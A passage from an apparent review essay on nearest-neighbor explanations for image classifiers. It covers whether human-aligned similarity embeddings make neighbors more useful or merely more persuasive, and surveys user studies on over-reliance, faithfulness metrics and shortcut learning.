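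A newer database of odd-one-out judgments of tissue images could help researchers choose harder test cases (Del Sordo, Daggett and colleagues, 2026, *An AI-Human Similarity Database for Studying Context-Dependent Representational Alignment in Medical Imaging*). In some triplets, all three images show the same disease, as the candidates for a neighbor explanation often do.

### Are human-aligned networks easier to understand?

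People might understand a network better if it organizes images as they do, even if its neighbors do not improve their decisions. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested this idea with six vision transformers. Two were trained to classify labeled images, and the other four were DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, each ideally responding to one visual pattern, such as an animal's eyes. For each feature, participants saw a computer-generated image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, along with maps of where in each photograph the feature responds. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to respond, and others described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

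The clicking score depends on how strongly the feature responds at the chosen place. Let p be the share of the image with a weaker response than the clicked point, and pμ the share with a response below the image's average. If p is at least pμ, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − pμ) / (1 − pμ)

Suppose a feature's response is below average in 70% of the image, and its response at the clicked point is higher than in 85% of the image. The score is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click on a point with an average response always scores 0.5, however widely the responses are spread, so the researchers can compare networks.

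They scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is how well a description matches the photographs, according to CLIP, and agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The researchers then correlated all three scores with the networks' agreement with human similarity judgments:

| Similarity judgments | Clicking | Plausibility of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions |
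|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS (coarse) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Levels, coarse | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Levels, class-boundary | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Levels, fine | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| NIGHTS (fine) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

Only the THINGS correlations are statistically significant, and even these come from just six networks.

Six networks are too few to show firmly that sharing people's broad categories makes features easier to understand. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.84 is about 0.1 to 0.98. The researchers also tested other possible predictors, such as classification accuracy, and report 33 correlations between predictors and interpretability scores. One or two of these would probably look significant by chance even if no relationship existed.

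The networks also differ in many ways besides their agreement with people. Features that respond to a small part of an image were easier to understand, and this property correlated even more strongly with clicking (0.91) and plausibility (0.99) than agreement on THINGS did. The researchers acknowledge that with six networks they cannot easily separate the effects of properties that occur together. They could test whether coarse agreement is the cause by training copies of one network to different levels of agreement and measuring whether people understand the features of the higher-agreement copies better.

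The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that fine agreement is high in most networks. If fine agreement barely differs among the six networks, a correlation across them could miss a real effect of fine similarity.

Even if the correlation were reliable, it would apply only to individual features, while a neighbor search combines all the numbers in an embedding. A network could have one easily understood feature for beaks and another for water, and still retrieve a goose for a duck because its embedding gives too much weight to water. The experiment did not show people any neighbors or ask them to judge a prediction.

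It does show that people can feel they understand a network when they do not. Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, averaging 3.68 on a five-point scale, yet DINOv2 scored lowest of the six networks on clicking and on agreement between descriptions. Researchers who test neighbor explanations should therefore measure what people can do with the explanations as well as how clear people say the explanations are.

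## What do neighbor explanations do to people's trust when the model is wrong?

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people saw neighbors but not the model's predictions, so the experiments couldn't test whether neighbors help people catch a model's mistakes. Several teams have tested this by showing both and asking people to judge each prediction. When the teams chose neighbors only for closeness to the query, people tended to accept more predictions, including wrong ones. Some other ways of choosing or displaying examples helped people find errors.

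### Why average accuracy and trust are not enough

Over-reliance means accepting wrong predictions, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Suppose people judge 100 predictions, 80 of which are right, first without neighbors and then with them. The numbers are invented:

| | Without neighbors | With neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Right predictions accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
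| Wrong predictions rejected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Correct decisions | 72 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

Trust and average accuracy both rise, yet people catch only half as many errors as before. The average also depends on how often the model is right. If a is the share of right predictions, then

accuracy = a · (share of right predictions accepted) + (1 − a) · (share of wrong predictions rejected)

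If half the predictions were wrong, the same percentages would put accuracy at 67.5% without neighbors and 60% with them. In this example, neighbors raise average accuracy only if the model is right more than two thirds of the time. Experimenters often show far more errors than a model normally makes, so their averages can misrepresent ordinary use.

### Plain neighbors and wrong predictions

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine having it and to choose a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. A fictitious program gave advice that was right two thirds of the time. One group saw only the advice, and a second also saw if-then rules. A third saw the advice with two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where the opposite advice had been right.

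People who saw examples followed the advice significantly more often than people who saw no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that examples persuade people even when the advice is wrong. This is an inference, because they did not count right and wrong advice separately, but it fits the results. If examples made people follow both right and wrong advice 12 points more often, accuracy would rise by only 4 points (12 × 2/3 − 12 × 1/3), which a study of this size could easily fail to detect. The study could also have failed to detect a somewhat larger gain from people following only the right advice more often.

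Written explanations can have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often when given a neutrally worded explanation than when given the prediction alone.

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, reported results separately for right and wrong predictions. They showed 349 people handwritten digits, each with the label a network had given it. Some people also saw the three nearest training images, while others saw three unrelated digits. For example, the nearest images for a "6" that the network had labeled "0" were zeros that looked like sixes.

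People rated the correctness of each label from 1 to 5. Showing neighbors raised the average rating of wrong labels from 1.62 to 1.82 in one experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in another. It had no reliable effect on the ratings of right labels or on trust in the system, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change. The effect was small, and the low ratings suggest that people still recognized most of the errors, as expected given that they could all read digits.

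Most people find bird species hard to identify. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), 355 laypeople accepted or rejected a program's labels for photographs of birds. About half the labels were wrong. Some people saw no neighbors, and others saw up to five training images from the predicted species.

The researchers also tested a classifier that compares parts of images. It takes the 50 nearest training images, finds the five best-matching pairs of small patches between each one and the query, and reranks the images by how similar those patches are. It then predicts the most common label among the top 20. Some people saw this classifier's neighbors with boxes around the matching patches, such as two heads or two wings, while others saw them without boxes.

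| Shown beside the prediction | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbors | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Plain nearest neighbors | about 96% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Neighbors ranked by matching parts, no boxes | about 93% | about 39% | 65.7% |
| Neighbors ranked by matching parts, with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

The approximate figures follow from the average accuracies and from the overall acceptance rates in the appendix of *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, assuming equal numbers of right and wrong predictions.

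Average accuracy was almost the same with plain neighbors as with none, but people who saw plain neighbors caught fewer errors. For example, 21 of them accepted "western gull" for a California gull. The neighbors may not explain this difference, because the two groups judged different classifiers' predictions on different images. The effect of the boxes is clearer, because the groups that saw neighbors with and without boxes judged the same classifier. Boxes raised error detection by about 15 points and lowered acceptance of correct predictions by about 7.

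The plain neighbors came from a nearest-neighbor classifier, so they were among the votes that produced the label. A mismatch between the explanation and the classifier cannot account for their poor performance. But people saw only votes for the winning species, even when other species had also received votes.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that plain neighbors mislead people because the program picks images that resemble the query as a whole, whether or not the label is right. The neighbors ranked by matching parts were also more varied, measured by LPIPS, so they gave people more evidence against a wrong label.

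On ImageNet's everyday objects, people did best without neighbors. Their average accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for people who saw plain neighbors. Judging by the acceptance rates, people without neighbors caught about 71% of errors, and those with plain neighbors caught about 56%. Boxes made no significant difference. People can often recognize such objects without help, so neighbors add less, and they can still make a wrong label look reasonable.

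### Showing neighbors from several classes

Neighbors from the predicted class cannot show that another class fits better. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a contrastive display that includes other likely classes. They recruited 60 volunteers at their university and asked each to accept or reject 30 bird labels. Thirty-three saw five neighbors from the predicted species, and the other 27 saw one neighbor from each of the five most probable species.

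| Neighbors shown | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 91.0% | 22.3% |
| One from each of five species | 79.8% | 49.3% |

The contrastive display made people more skeptical, but it also helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones. With one species, people accepted right predictions 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and with five species the difference was 29 points. Average accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6%, though about two points of that gain arose because the one-species group happened to see a larger share of wrong predictions.

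People still accepted half of the wrong labels, even though the correct species was probably often on the screen. When the underlying classifier's first choice was wrong, the correct species was among its next four choices about 82% of the time.

These neighbors also helped determine the label. The classifier gives each species a probability, and a second network estimates how likely it is that the query image and the species' nearest training image show the same kind of bird. The program multiplies the two numbers. In one case, the classifier gave indigo bunting 57%, blue grosbeak 24% and lazuli bunting 16%, and the second network's scores were 0.00, 0.36 and 0.98. The products are 0, 0.09 and 0.16, so the program correctly chose lazuli bunting. Showing all three neighbors lets users see a comparison that the program actually made.

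The program normally labels 88.6% of birds correctly, but about half the labels in the experiment were wrong. If people in ordinary use accepted correct labels and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as in the experiment, they would decide correctly 83% of the time with one species and 76% with five, compared with 89% if they accepted every label.

For every 100 birds, the contrastive display would catch about three more errors but lead people to reject about ten more correct labels. So it is worth using if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct label. That could well be true for pneumonia, where rejecting a prediction might only mean a second look at the X-ray. However, people might behave differently when errors are rare.

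*Probable-Class Nearest-Neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that showing people neighbors from several classes also improved their decisions about dog breeds.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, explanations that pointed to relevant parts of the evidence did not increase people's reliance on wrong advice compared with no explanation. The researchers think such explanations make flaws easier to notice, but warn that selectively chosen evidence could be highly persuasive. Neighbor explanations select evidence when they show only examples from the predicted class.

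### Choosing typical examples instead of close ones

A program can also help people find errors while showing only the predicted class. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tested this with digits in Kannada, an Indian script the participants did not know. An earlier experiment, *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022), compared Kannada digits with familiar ones, and people struggled to use neighbors to judge the Kannada ones.

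The new method first finds regions of the image that matter for recognizing each digit. It also makes a typical image P of the digit by taking the median brightness of every pixel across the training images. It then gives each training image N of the predicted digit the score

L = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

Each mask Mᵢ keeps the pixels in one important region and sets the rest to zero. The program shows the three images with the lowest scores, which look most typical in those regions. If the label is wrong, the query should look out of place beside them.

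In the experiment, 98 people judged 36 labels, half of them wrong. One group saw three plain neighbors and the other saw three images chosen by the new method. People rated the correctness of each label from 1 to 5:

| Measure | Plain neighbors | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong labels | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of right labels | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Labels judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
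| Time per label | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The typical examples led people to rate wrong labels as less correct without affecting their ratings of right ones. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not differ significantly, so people judged the labels more accurately without feeling that they had received a better explanation. They still missed many errors, and wrong labels received much higher ratings than in the earlier experiments with familiar digits.

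The typical examples were farther from the query (6.87 on average) than the plain neighbors (4.92). The formula does not include the query. If the program applies it to every training image of a digit, as Ford and Keane describe, it will show the same three images for every query with that label. The experiment is therefore better evidence for showing typical examples than for an improved method of finding neighbors. It also shows that people can detect errors more easily with examples that resemble the query less.

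### When do people override a prediction?

People judge a prediction by more than its explanation. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they used a model's predictions. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's profession from a biography. Everyone first answered 16 questions alone, then again with the model's help. The model was right on 10 of the 16.

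For half the questions, people saw which features had influenced the prediction. For the others, they saw the two nearest training examples, each with its true label and the label the model had given it.

Chen and colleagues identified three reasons why people overrode the model. Some already had a strong opinion about the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers can earn a good salary, so ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others used their knowledge of particular features to find fault with the explanation, and still others saw signs that the model was unreliable.

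With examples, people answered about 71% of questions correctly in both tasks, compared with about 60% on their own. The model was 62.5% accurate. When the model was wrong, people were about as accurate with examples as they had been on their own, whereas showing them influential features made them less accurate. No group saw only the prediction, so the experiment did not test whether examples reduced over-reliance compared with seeing the prediction alone.

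When the model was wrong and people saw examples, they were much more likely to end up right if their first answer had been right. They did so in 24 of 38 cases, compared with 10 of 40 when their first answer had been wrong.

The model's record on the two neighbors mattered too. The table combines both tasks and counts only questions where the model's prediction was wrong:

| Model's labels for the two neighbors | People's final answer was right |
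|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| One wrong | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| Both right | 9 of 33 (27%) |

In this experiment, the model never mislabeled both neighbors when its prediction was right, so two mislabeled neighbors reliably signaled a wrong prediction. A developer could easily show the model's label for each neighbor beside the true one in a neighbor explanation. But the numbers are small, most participants had experience with machine learning, and some questions may have been easier for other reasons.

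### Is a less convincing explanation worse?

Some researchers ask people how convincing an explanation is instead of whether they accept the prediction. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson had 89 people use a program that predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It justified each prediction with the most similar past case. Sometimes it added a list of similarities and differences, or a counterexample, which was the most similar case with the opposite outcome. About half the predictions were wrong, but the researchers did not say which.

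Adding a counterexample made the explanations less convincing and lowered trust. This does not by itself mean the explanations were worse, because when half the predictions are wrong, a display that helps people notice errors should be less convincing on average. Gates and colleagues did not report ratings of each display separately for right and wrong predictions, so the drop could mean either that people judged the predictions better or that they became more doubtful of all of them.

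How convincing people found the explanations depended on whether the prediction was correct and how similar the past case was. Wrong predictions and less similar cases appeared to lower the ratings, but Gates and colleagues say they cannot be sure of the direction.

*HIVE* (2021) tested several kinds of visual explanation in experiments with nearly 1,000 people, including explanations from models that compare parts of an image with parts of training images. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to pick the correct prediction from four, each shown with its explanation, they succeeded only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

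*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people rate vague qualities unreliably on a fine scale. It adds that *HIVE* did not show participants how strongly each part had matched, although the models used that information. *HIVE*'s results may therefore underestimate how well people could do with a fuller display.

### How directly do these studies test human-aligned similarity?

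The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to compare their results:

| Study | Examples per prediction | Classes shown | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues | 2 | Advised and opposite | Laypeople |
| Ford and colleagues | 3 | Predicted only | Laypeople, familiar digits |
| Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen | Up to 5 | Predicted only | Laypeople |
| Nguyen, Chen and colleagues | 5 | One or five | Lay volunteers |
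| Ford and Keane | 3 | Predicted only | Laypeople, unfamiliar script |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | Those of the nearest examples | Mostly technical |
| Gates and colleagues | 1 or 2 | One or both | Mostly technical |

The best evidence for contrast comes from the bird experiment that kept the number of images at five and changed only the classes they came from. No study in the table tested whether several neighbors from one class work better than a single neighbor. None tested professionals on their own work either, though a radiologist may be better than a layperson at noticing that a neighbor lacks an important sign of disease.

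None of these experiments varied how closely the embedding matched people's similarity judgments. The researchers changed the classes, the rule for choosing examples or the information displayed with them. Gates and colleagues included cases with different degrees of similarity, but calculated similarity by weighting every feature equally instead of asking people. *HIVE* found a gap between people's similarity judgments and the similarity the models computed, but did not compare models with larger and smaller gaps.

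Liu and colleagues compared ordinary and human-aligned embeddings but did not show people the model's predictions, so the effect of human-aligned neighbors on over-reliance remains untested. Neighbors that more closely resemble the input could make a wrong label harder to reject if they all come from the predicted class, but could help people see that another class is a better match if they come from several classes.

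## When is a look-alike neighbor evidence, and when does it only persuade?

No one has yet tested whether human-aligned neighbors help people catch wrong predictions. In principle, this depends on how the neighbors relate to the label and on whether look-alikes appear less often beside wrong predictions than beside right ones.

### Three ways to use a human-aligned embedding

A developer can build human-aligned similarity into a program in three ways:

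| Design | What produces the label | Where the neighbors come from |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Votes of the nearest training examples in a human-aligned embedding | The examples that voted |
| Shared embedding | A separate layer that receives the human-aligned embedding | The same embedding |
| Second model | A classifier with its own embedding | A human-aligned network that the classifier never uses |

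In the voting design, the neighbors shown are the ones that produced the label. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that neighbor explanations are sound only for nearest-neighbor classifiers and similar methods. An explanation is sound if everything it implies about the program is true. Dodge gives the example of a different kind of program, which predicted whether defendants would reoffend and explained each prediction with the outcomes of past defendants who had identical recorded features. In 16% of test cases, fewer than half of those defendants had the predicted outcome, so the explanation contradicted the prediction.

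Liu and colleagues' joint training is an example of the shared-embedding design. A small extra network turns the embedding into a label, so distances between embeddings play no direct part in the prediction. The neighbors still constrain the label somewhat, because the extra network receives nothing but the embedding. Suppose it is a single linear layer that computes w · x plus a constant and answers "pneumonia" when the result is positive. For two X-rays with embeddings a and b, the results can differ by at most

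|w · a − w · b| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖a − b‖

If ‖w‖ is 2 and the query's result is 0.8, a neighbor at distance 0.3 must have a result of at least 0.2, so the classifier would call it pneumonia too. At distance 0.5 the result could be −0.2, and the label could differ. (The layer that Liu and colleagues used is not linear, but a similar limit applies with a different constant.)

This limit applies to the label but not to the reasons for it. Training on similarity judgments puts features that people notice into the embedding, but the final layer can give those features a weight of zero. A jointly trained classifier could therefore still label waterbirds by the water, as in the earlier example.

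The second-model design has no such limit, so two X-rays can be almost identical in the human-aligned embedding and still get opposite labels from the classifier. The design is convenient because the developer does not have to retrain the classifier, but an off-the-shelf perceptual metric may not even produce plausible neighbors. Liu and colleagues found that LPIPS matched at most 55.0% of people's similarity choices for butterflies and moths, compared with 63.1% for the better of two ordinary classifiers' embeddings.

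### Persuasion, or a way to check the answer?

Liu and colleagues object to the second-model design because the neighbors and the label come from different embeddings. They call the result "persuasion rather than justification" because it misleads users who read the neighbors as the classifier's reasons.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a single decision only if it lets the person check the answer, and that even an unfaithful explanation can do this. Suppose a program answers that a maze has a way out and draws the path as its explanation. A person can confirm the answer by following the path, however the program found it.

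Fok and Weld's review lists 29 results from experiments with AI advice and explanations. In five of them, people given explanations clearly did better than both people alone and the AI alone. Those were the same five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people check the AI's advice. They made that judgment themselves, after the results were public, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

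A neighbor is less conclusive than a path through a maze, because an X-ray that resembles a confirmed case of pneumonia may also resemble a normal one. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where a program must identify the closest. They expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help a person, but that drawing only the path to the recommended exit would not, because the person could not compare it with the others. By the same reasoning, neighbors from several classes let a person check a label better than neighbors from the predicted class alone. This fits the bird experiment in which people caught more errors when they saw several species.

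The reply therefore supports the second-model design for single decisions if the display includes the alternatives, but it does not support presenting the neighbors as the classifier's reasons. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do. A doctor who sees hundreds of neighbors with closely matching lungs may conclude that the classifier relies on the lungs, and then trust it on X-rays from a new hospital where it fails. A developer could reduce this risk by labeling the neighbors "similar cases with confirmed diagnoses" and omitting the word "because".

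### When does resemblance count as evidence?

A look-alike should raise a person's confidence only if look-alikes are more common beside right predictions than beside wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of being right after a look-alike = odds before × (share of right predictions with a look-alike) / (share of wrong predictions with a look-alike)

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, so the odds that a prediction is right are 9 to 1. Suppose also that the neighbor looks like the query in 60% of right cases and 30% of wrong ones. Dividing 60% by 30% gives a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles the odds to 18 to 1. A look-alike neighbor therefore raises the chance that the prediction is right from 90% to 94.7%.

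The developer now makes the embedding more human-aligned, and look-alikes appear beside 95% of right predictions. What this does for the user depends on how often they appear beside wrong ones. The table shows two possibilities for 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong:

| Look-alikes beside right and wrong predictions | Chance of being right after a look-alike | Chance of being right after a mismatch | Number of mismatches | Wrong predictions among them |
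|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% (before) | 94.7% | 83.7% | 430 | 70 |
| 95% and 90% | 90.5% | 81.8% | 55 | 10 |
| 95% and 30% | 96.6% | 39.1% | 115 | 70 |

With rates of 95% and 90%, almost every explanation looks good, but a look-alike now provides almost no evidence that the prediction is correct. The number of wrong predictions with a convincing neighbor rises from 30 to 90. Users who learned to rely on look-alikes before the change would now be overconfident.

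With rates of 95% and 30%, the main benefit comes from the mismatches. A person who double-checks every mismatch finds the same 70 errors as before, but checks only 115 cases instead of 430.

Fok and Weld propose strategy-graded reliance, which judges reliance by whether a person follows the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are. Suppose a doctor working alone would be right in 70% of the mismatched cases. With rates of 95% and 30%, the program has only a 39% chance of being right after a mismatch, so the doctor should ignore it. In the other two rows, the program is still more likely to be right than the doctor, so the neighbors should not affect whether the doctor follows it.

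Closer agreement with human judgment helps only if the examples people find more similar are also more likely to have the correct label. Similarity benchmarks do not measure this, but a developer could use a small set of labeled images to estimate how often the example real users find most similar has the correct label, as Liu and colleagues did for simulated people in their insect experiment. If that share is low, the developer can expect look-alikes to often support wrong labels.

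The same simulation suggests that alignment can also make the neighbors of wrong predictions more convincing. When two neighbors came from the correct class, the simulated person found the jointly trained embedding's neighbor more similar than the ordinary embedding's 81% to 92% of the time, depending on the features the person used. When both came from the wrong class, the figure was 92% to 97%. A wrong prediction gets its supporting neighbor from the wrong class, so this looks more like the second row of the table than the third. But the classifier in the simulation made no errors, and the comparisons show only which neighbor looked closer, not whether either looked close enough to count as a look-alike.

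Closeness to neighbors can indicate whether a prediction is correct when it is compared across classes. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed a trust score in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* that measures how much a classifier agrees with a modified nearest-neighbor classifier. High scores identified correct predictions, and low scores incorrect ones, more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did. A search restricted to the predicted class loses this comparison with other classes.

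This means the human-aligned network could also give users a reason to recheck a prediction, if it searches every class and its nearest example has a different label. Such disagreement is most useful when the two models make different mistakes, so it helps here that the classifier never used the human-aligned embedding.

When the model's prediction is wrong, the persuasive display that Liu and colleagues tested shows the user the most similar example from the wrong class and the least similar example from the right class. They warn that this could lead users to rely too much on the model.

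### Can a strange neighbor be a useful warning?

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognize pneumonia by a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. The nearest neighbors it finds for an X-ray may share the tag but show quite different lungs, which could make a doctor suspicious. If a second, human-aligned model chose the neighbors instead, they would show similar lungs, and the doctor would see nothing wrong. On this view, alignment hides the classifier's reliance on the tag without correcting it.

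Training examples can expose a classifier's reliance on backgrounds. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) examined such a classifier and ranked its training images with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. For 50 test images with a telltale background, an average of 91% of the top-ranked training images also had one.

People may still miss the pattern. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some classifiers relied on a planted signal, such as a tag or a blurred background. Showing people influential training examples did not help them detect this, even when the researchers had told them about possible signals. The researchers advise testing with an input that contains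 the suspected signal. But the user has to suspect the signal first, because the neighbors of an X-ray without the tag may look normal.

These results may not apply to neighbors from an embedding, because influence functions often select odd examples for reasons specific to the method. Hanawa and colleagues found that the top-ranked example belonged to the predicted class only 37% of the time on average. Influence functions repeatedly selected the same few training examples for unrelated inputs. These examples had unusually large gradients, which means that small changes to the network's weights could greatly change the error on them. A strange example can therefore reflect a fault in the ranking method rather than in the classifier.

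This is also the main argument for alignment. A user who sees an unintelligible neighbor cannot tell whether the classifier relies on something irrelevant, has found a real sign of disease that the user doesn't know, or is paired with a poor search method. Hanawa and colleagues warn that nonsensical neighbors may lead people to ignore accurate models, citing research on how people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In the invented example, 360 of the 430 mismatches before alignment appeared beside correct predictions, so a user who took each mismatch as a sign of error would be wrong about five times out of six and could easily start ignoring mismatches.

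Both arguments can be right, because they concern different users. A developer looking for faults should see the classifier's own neighbors, especially for inputs that contain a suspected shortcut. A doctor deciding about one patient needs cases comparable to the patient's X-ray. A program could also run both searches and flag predictions for which the two return very different images, although none of these studies tested that.

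### Do the neighbors depend on the classifier?

Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 similarity measures. They tested faithfulness with the randomization test described earlier, which compares the trained network with a random one. They tested plausibility by checking whether the top example belonged to the predicted class and to the right subclass. For the subclass test, they randomly merged a dataset's classes into two, trained a classifier on the merged classes, and checked whether a cat's neighbor, for example, was also a cat and not a frog from the same merged class.

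| Similarity measure | Changes with the network? | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw input | No | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Cosine, last layer | Yes | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all layers | Not reliably | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine of gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Cosine similarity over all layers gave plausible neighbors but failed the randomization test for faithfulness. The influence function passed the test but gave poor neighbors.

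Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, which treats two examples as similar if learning from them would change the weights in the same direction. For a simple linear classifier, it equals

cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are the inputs, and r is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the label. The label is the predicted class for the query and the true class for a training example. Suppose the classifier gives the query a probability of 0.8 for duck and 0.2 for goose, so r = (−0.2, 0.2). A training duck with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has r′ = (−0.1, 0.1), and the cosine between r and r′ is 1. A training goose with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 has r′ = (0.3, −0.3), and the cosine is −1. If the duck's input has a cosine of 0.707 with the query's and the goose's has 0.997, the duck's final score is 0.707 and the goose's is −0.997.

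With two classes, this formula ranks every example with the predicted label above all others, as long as the inputs' cosines are positive. The 99.6% therefore largely reflects the labels in the formula and is weak evidence that the neighbors support the prediction. The subclass result is more informative because the label part alone scored at about chance on that test. The cosine of gradients beat the cosine over all layers there by only 1.5 points.

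A second model that searches the whole training set fails the randomization test, because changing the classifier doesn't change the neighbors it finds. If it searches only the predicted class, its neighbors change whenever the predicted label does. The neighbors could then seem to reflect the classifier's internal workings, even though they depend on the classifier only through its predicted label.

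### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define faithfulness by how the classifier labels other inputs. Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same predicted label. Sufficiency is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same predicted label, even if that input would be given a different explanation. For neighbor explanations, they suggest that a stored example "applies" to every input within some distance τ.

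Suppose a stored duck image is the nearest neighbor of many photographs, and the classifier labels 80% of them "duck" and 20% "goose". For a photograph labeled "duck", consistency is 0.8. If the classifier gives the label "duck" to only 60% of all photographs within distance τ of the stored image, sufficiency is 0.6.

Restricting the search to the predicted class makes consistency meaningless. Two inputs can share a neighbor only if the classifier predicts that neighbor's label for both, so consistency is always 1, even for a second model unrelated to the classifier. Sufficiency avoids this problem because it also counts nearby inputs with other predicted labels.

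Sufficiency can also favor the second-model design. If the classifier gives the same label to nearly all X-rays that look like a certain case, that case helps a person predict the classifier's behavior, even though the classifier never used the embedding that selected it. A neighbor can therefore be faithful to the classifier's behavior without showing how the classifier reaches its labels.

Consistency and sufficiency are hard to estimate when the training set is large. If every test image has a different nearest neighbor, no two explanations match, and a developer cannot check consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that in this case two explanation methods can produce identical explanations on any finite sample, even though one scores 1 on both measures and the other scores 0.5. A developer can avoid this by choosing neighbors from a small set of representative examples, so that each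 one comes up often.

The results also depend on the inputs. When Dasgupta and colleagues split census records into two groups with different shares of high earners, a different explanation method had the highest consistency in each group. A hospital should therefore measure faithfulness on its own patients. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that rankings of the same explanations also depend on the criterion used.

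### When the explanation improves more than the model

Joint training might make a model's neighbors look more reasonable without making its predictions depend on better evidence. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested a similar possibility for heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter to a prediction. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts that often gave away the label, such as a colored square in the corner. They then trained classifiers with various extra objectives and tested them on images where the shortcuts no longer matched the labels.

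Some objectives pushed the heat maps toward the clothing, raising the share that fell on it by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with the background removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heat maps less.

The researchers also measured fidelity, their term for faithfulness, by altering the image regions a heat map ranked as important and checking how much the prediction changed. Fidelity did not reliably improve with either plausibility or accuracy. In one case with the colored square, the classifier came to rely more on the clothing and the heat maps moved toward it, but fidelity fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think the heat maps moved further than the classifier's behavior did, so they no longer showed how much it still relied on the square.

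They interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Training on similarity judgments could cause the same problem, since a network can learn to place look-alikes together while its final layer still uses a shortcut. The experiment used artificial images and did not test neighbors, so it shows that this kind of failure is possible but not how common it is for neighbor explanations.

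Their test of reliance, which compared a classifier's accuracy on images showing only the clothing with its accuracy on images showing only the shortcut, would be easy to adapt. A developer could run it before and after joint training. If the neighbors look better but the gap between the two accuracies stays the same, the training has changed the explanation more than it has changed the classifier.

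### An experiment to separate trustworthiness from persuasion

A direct test needs a classifier whose cues are partly known. Researchers could train one classifier on ordinary chest X-rays and another on X-rays where a tag often appears with pneumonia, and confirm that the second relies on the tag. Each doctor would then accept or reject predictions in one of four conditions: with no neighbors, or with neighbors from the classifier's own embedding, a jointly trained embedding, or a separate human-aligned model. In each condition with neighbors, half the doctors would see neighbors from only the predicted class, and half would see neighbors from both classes.

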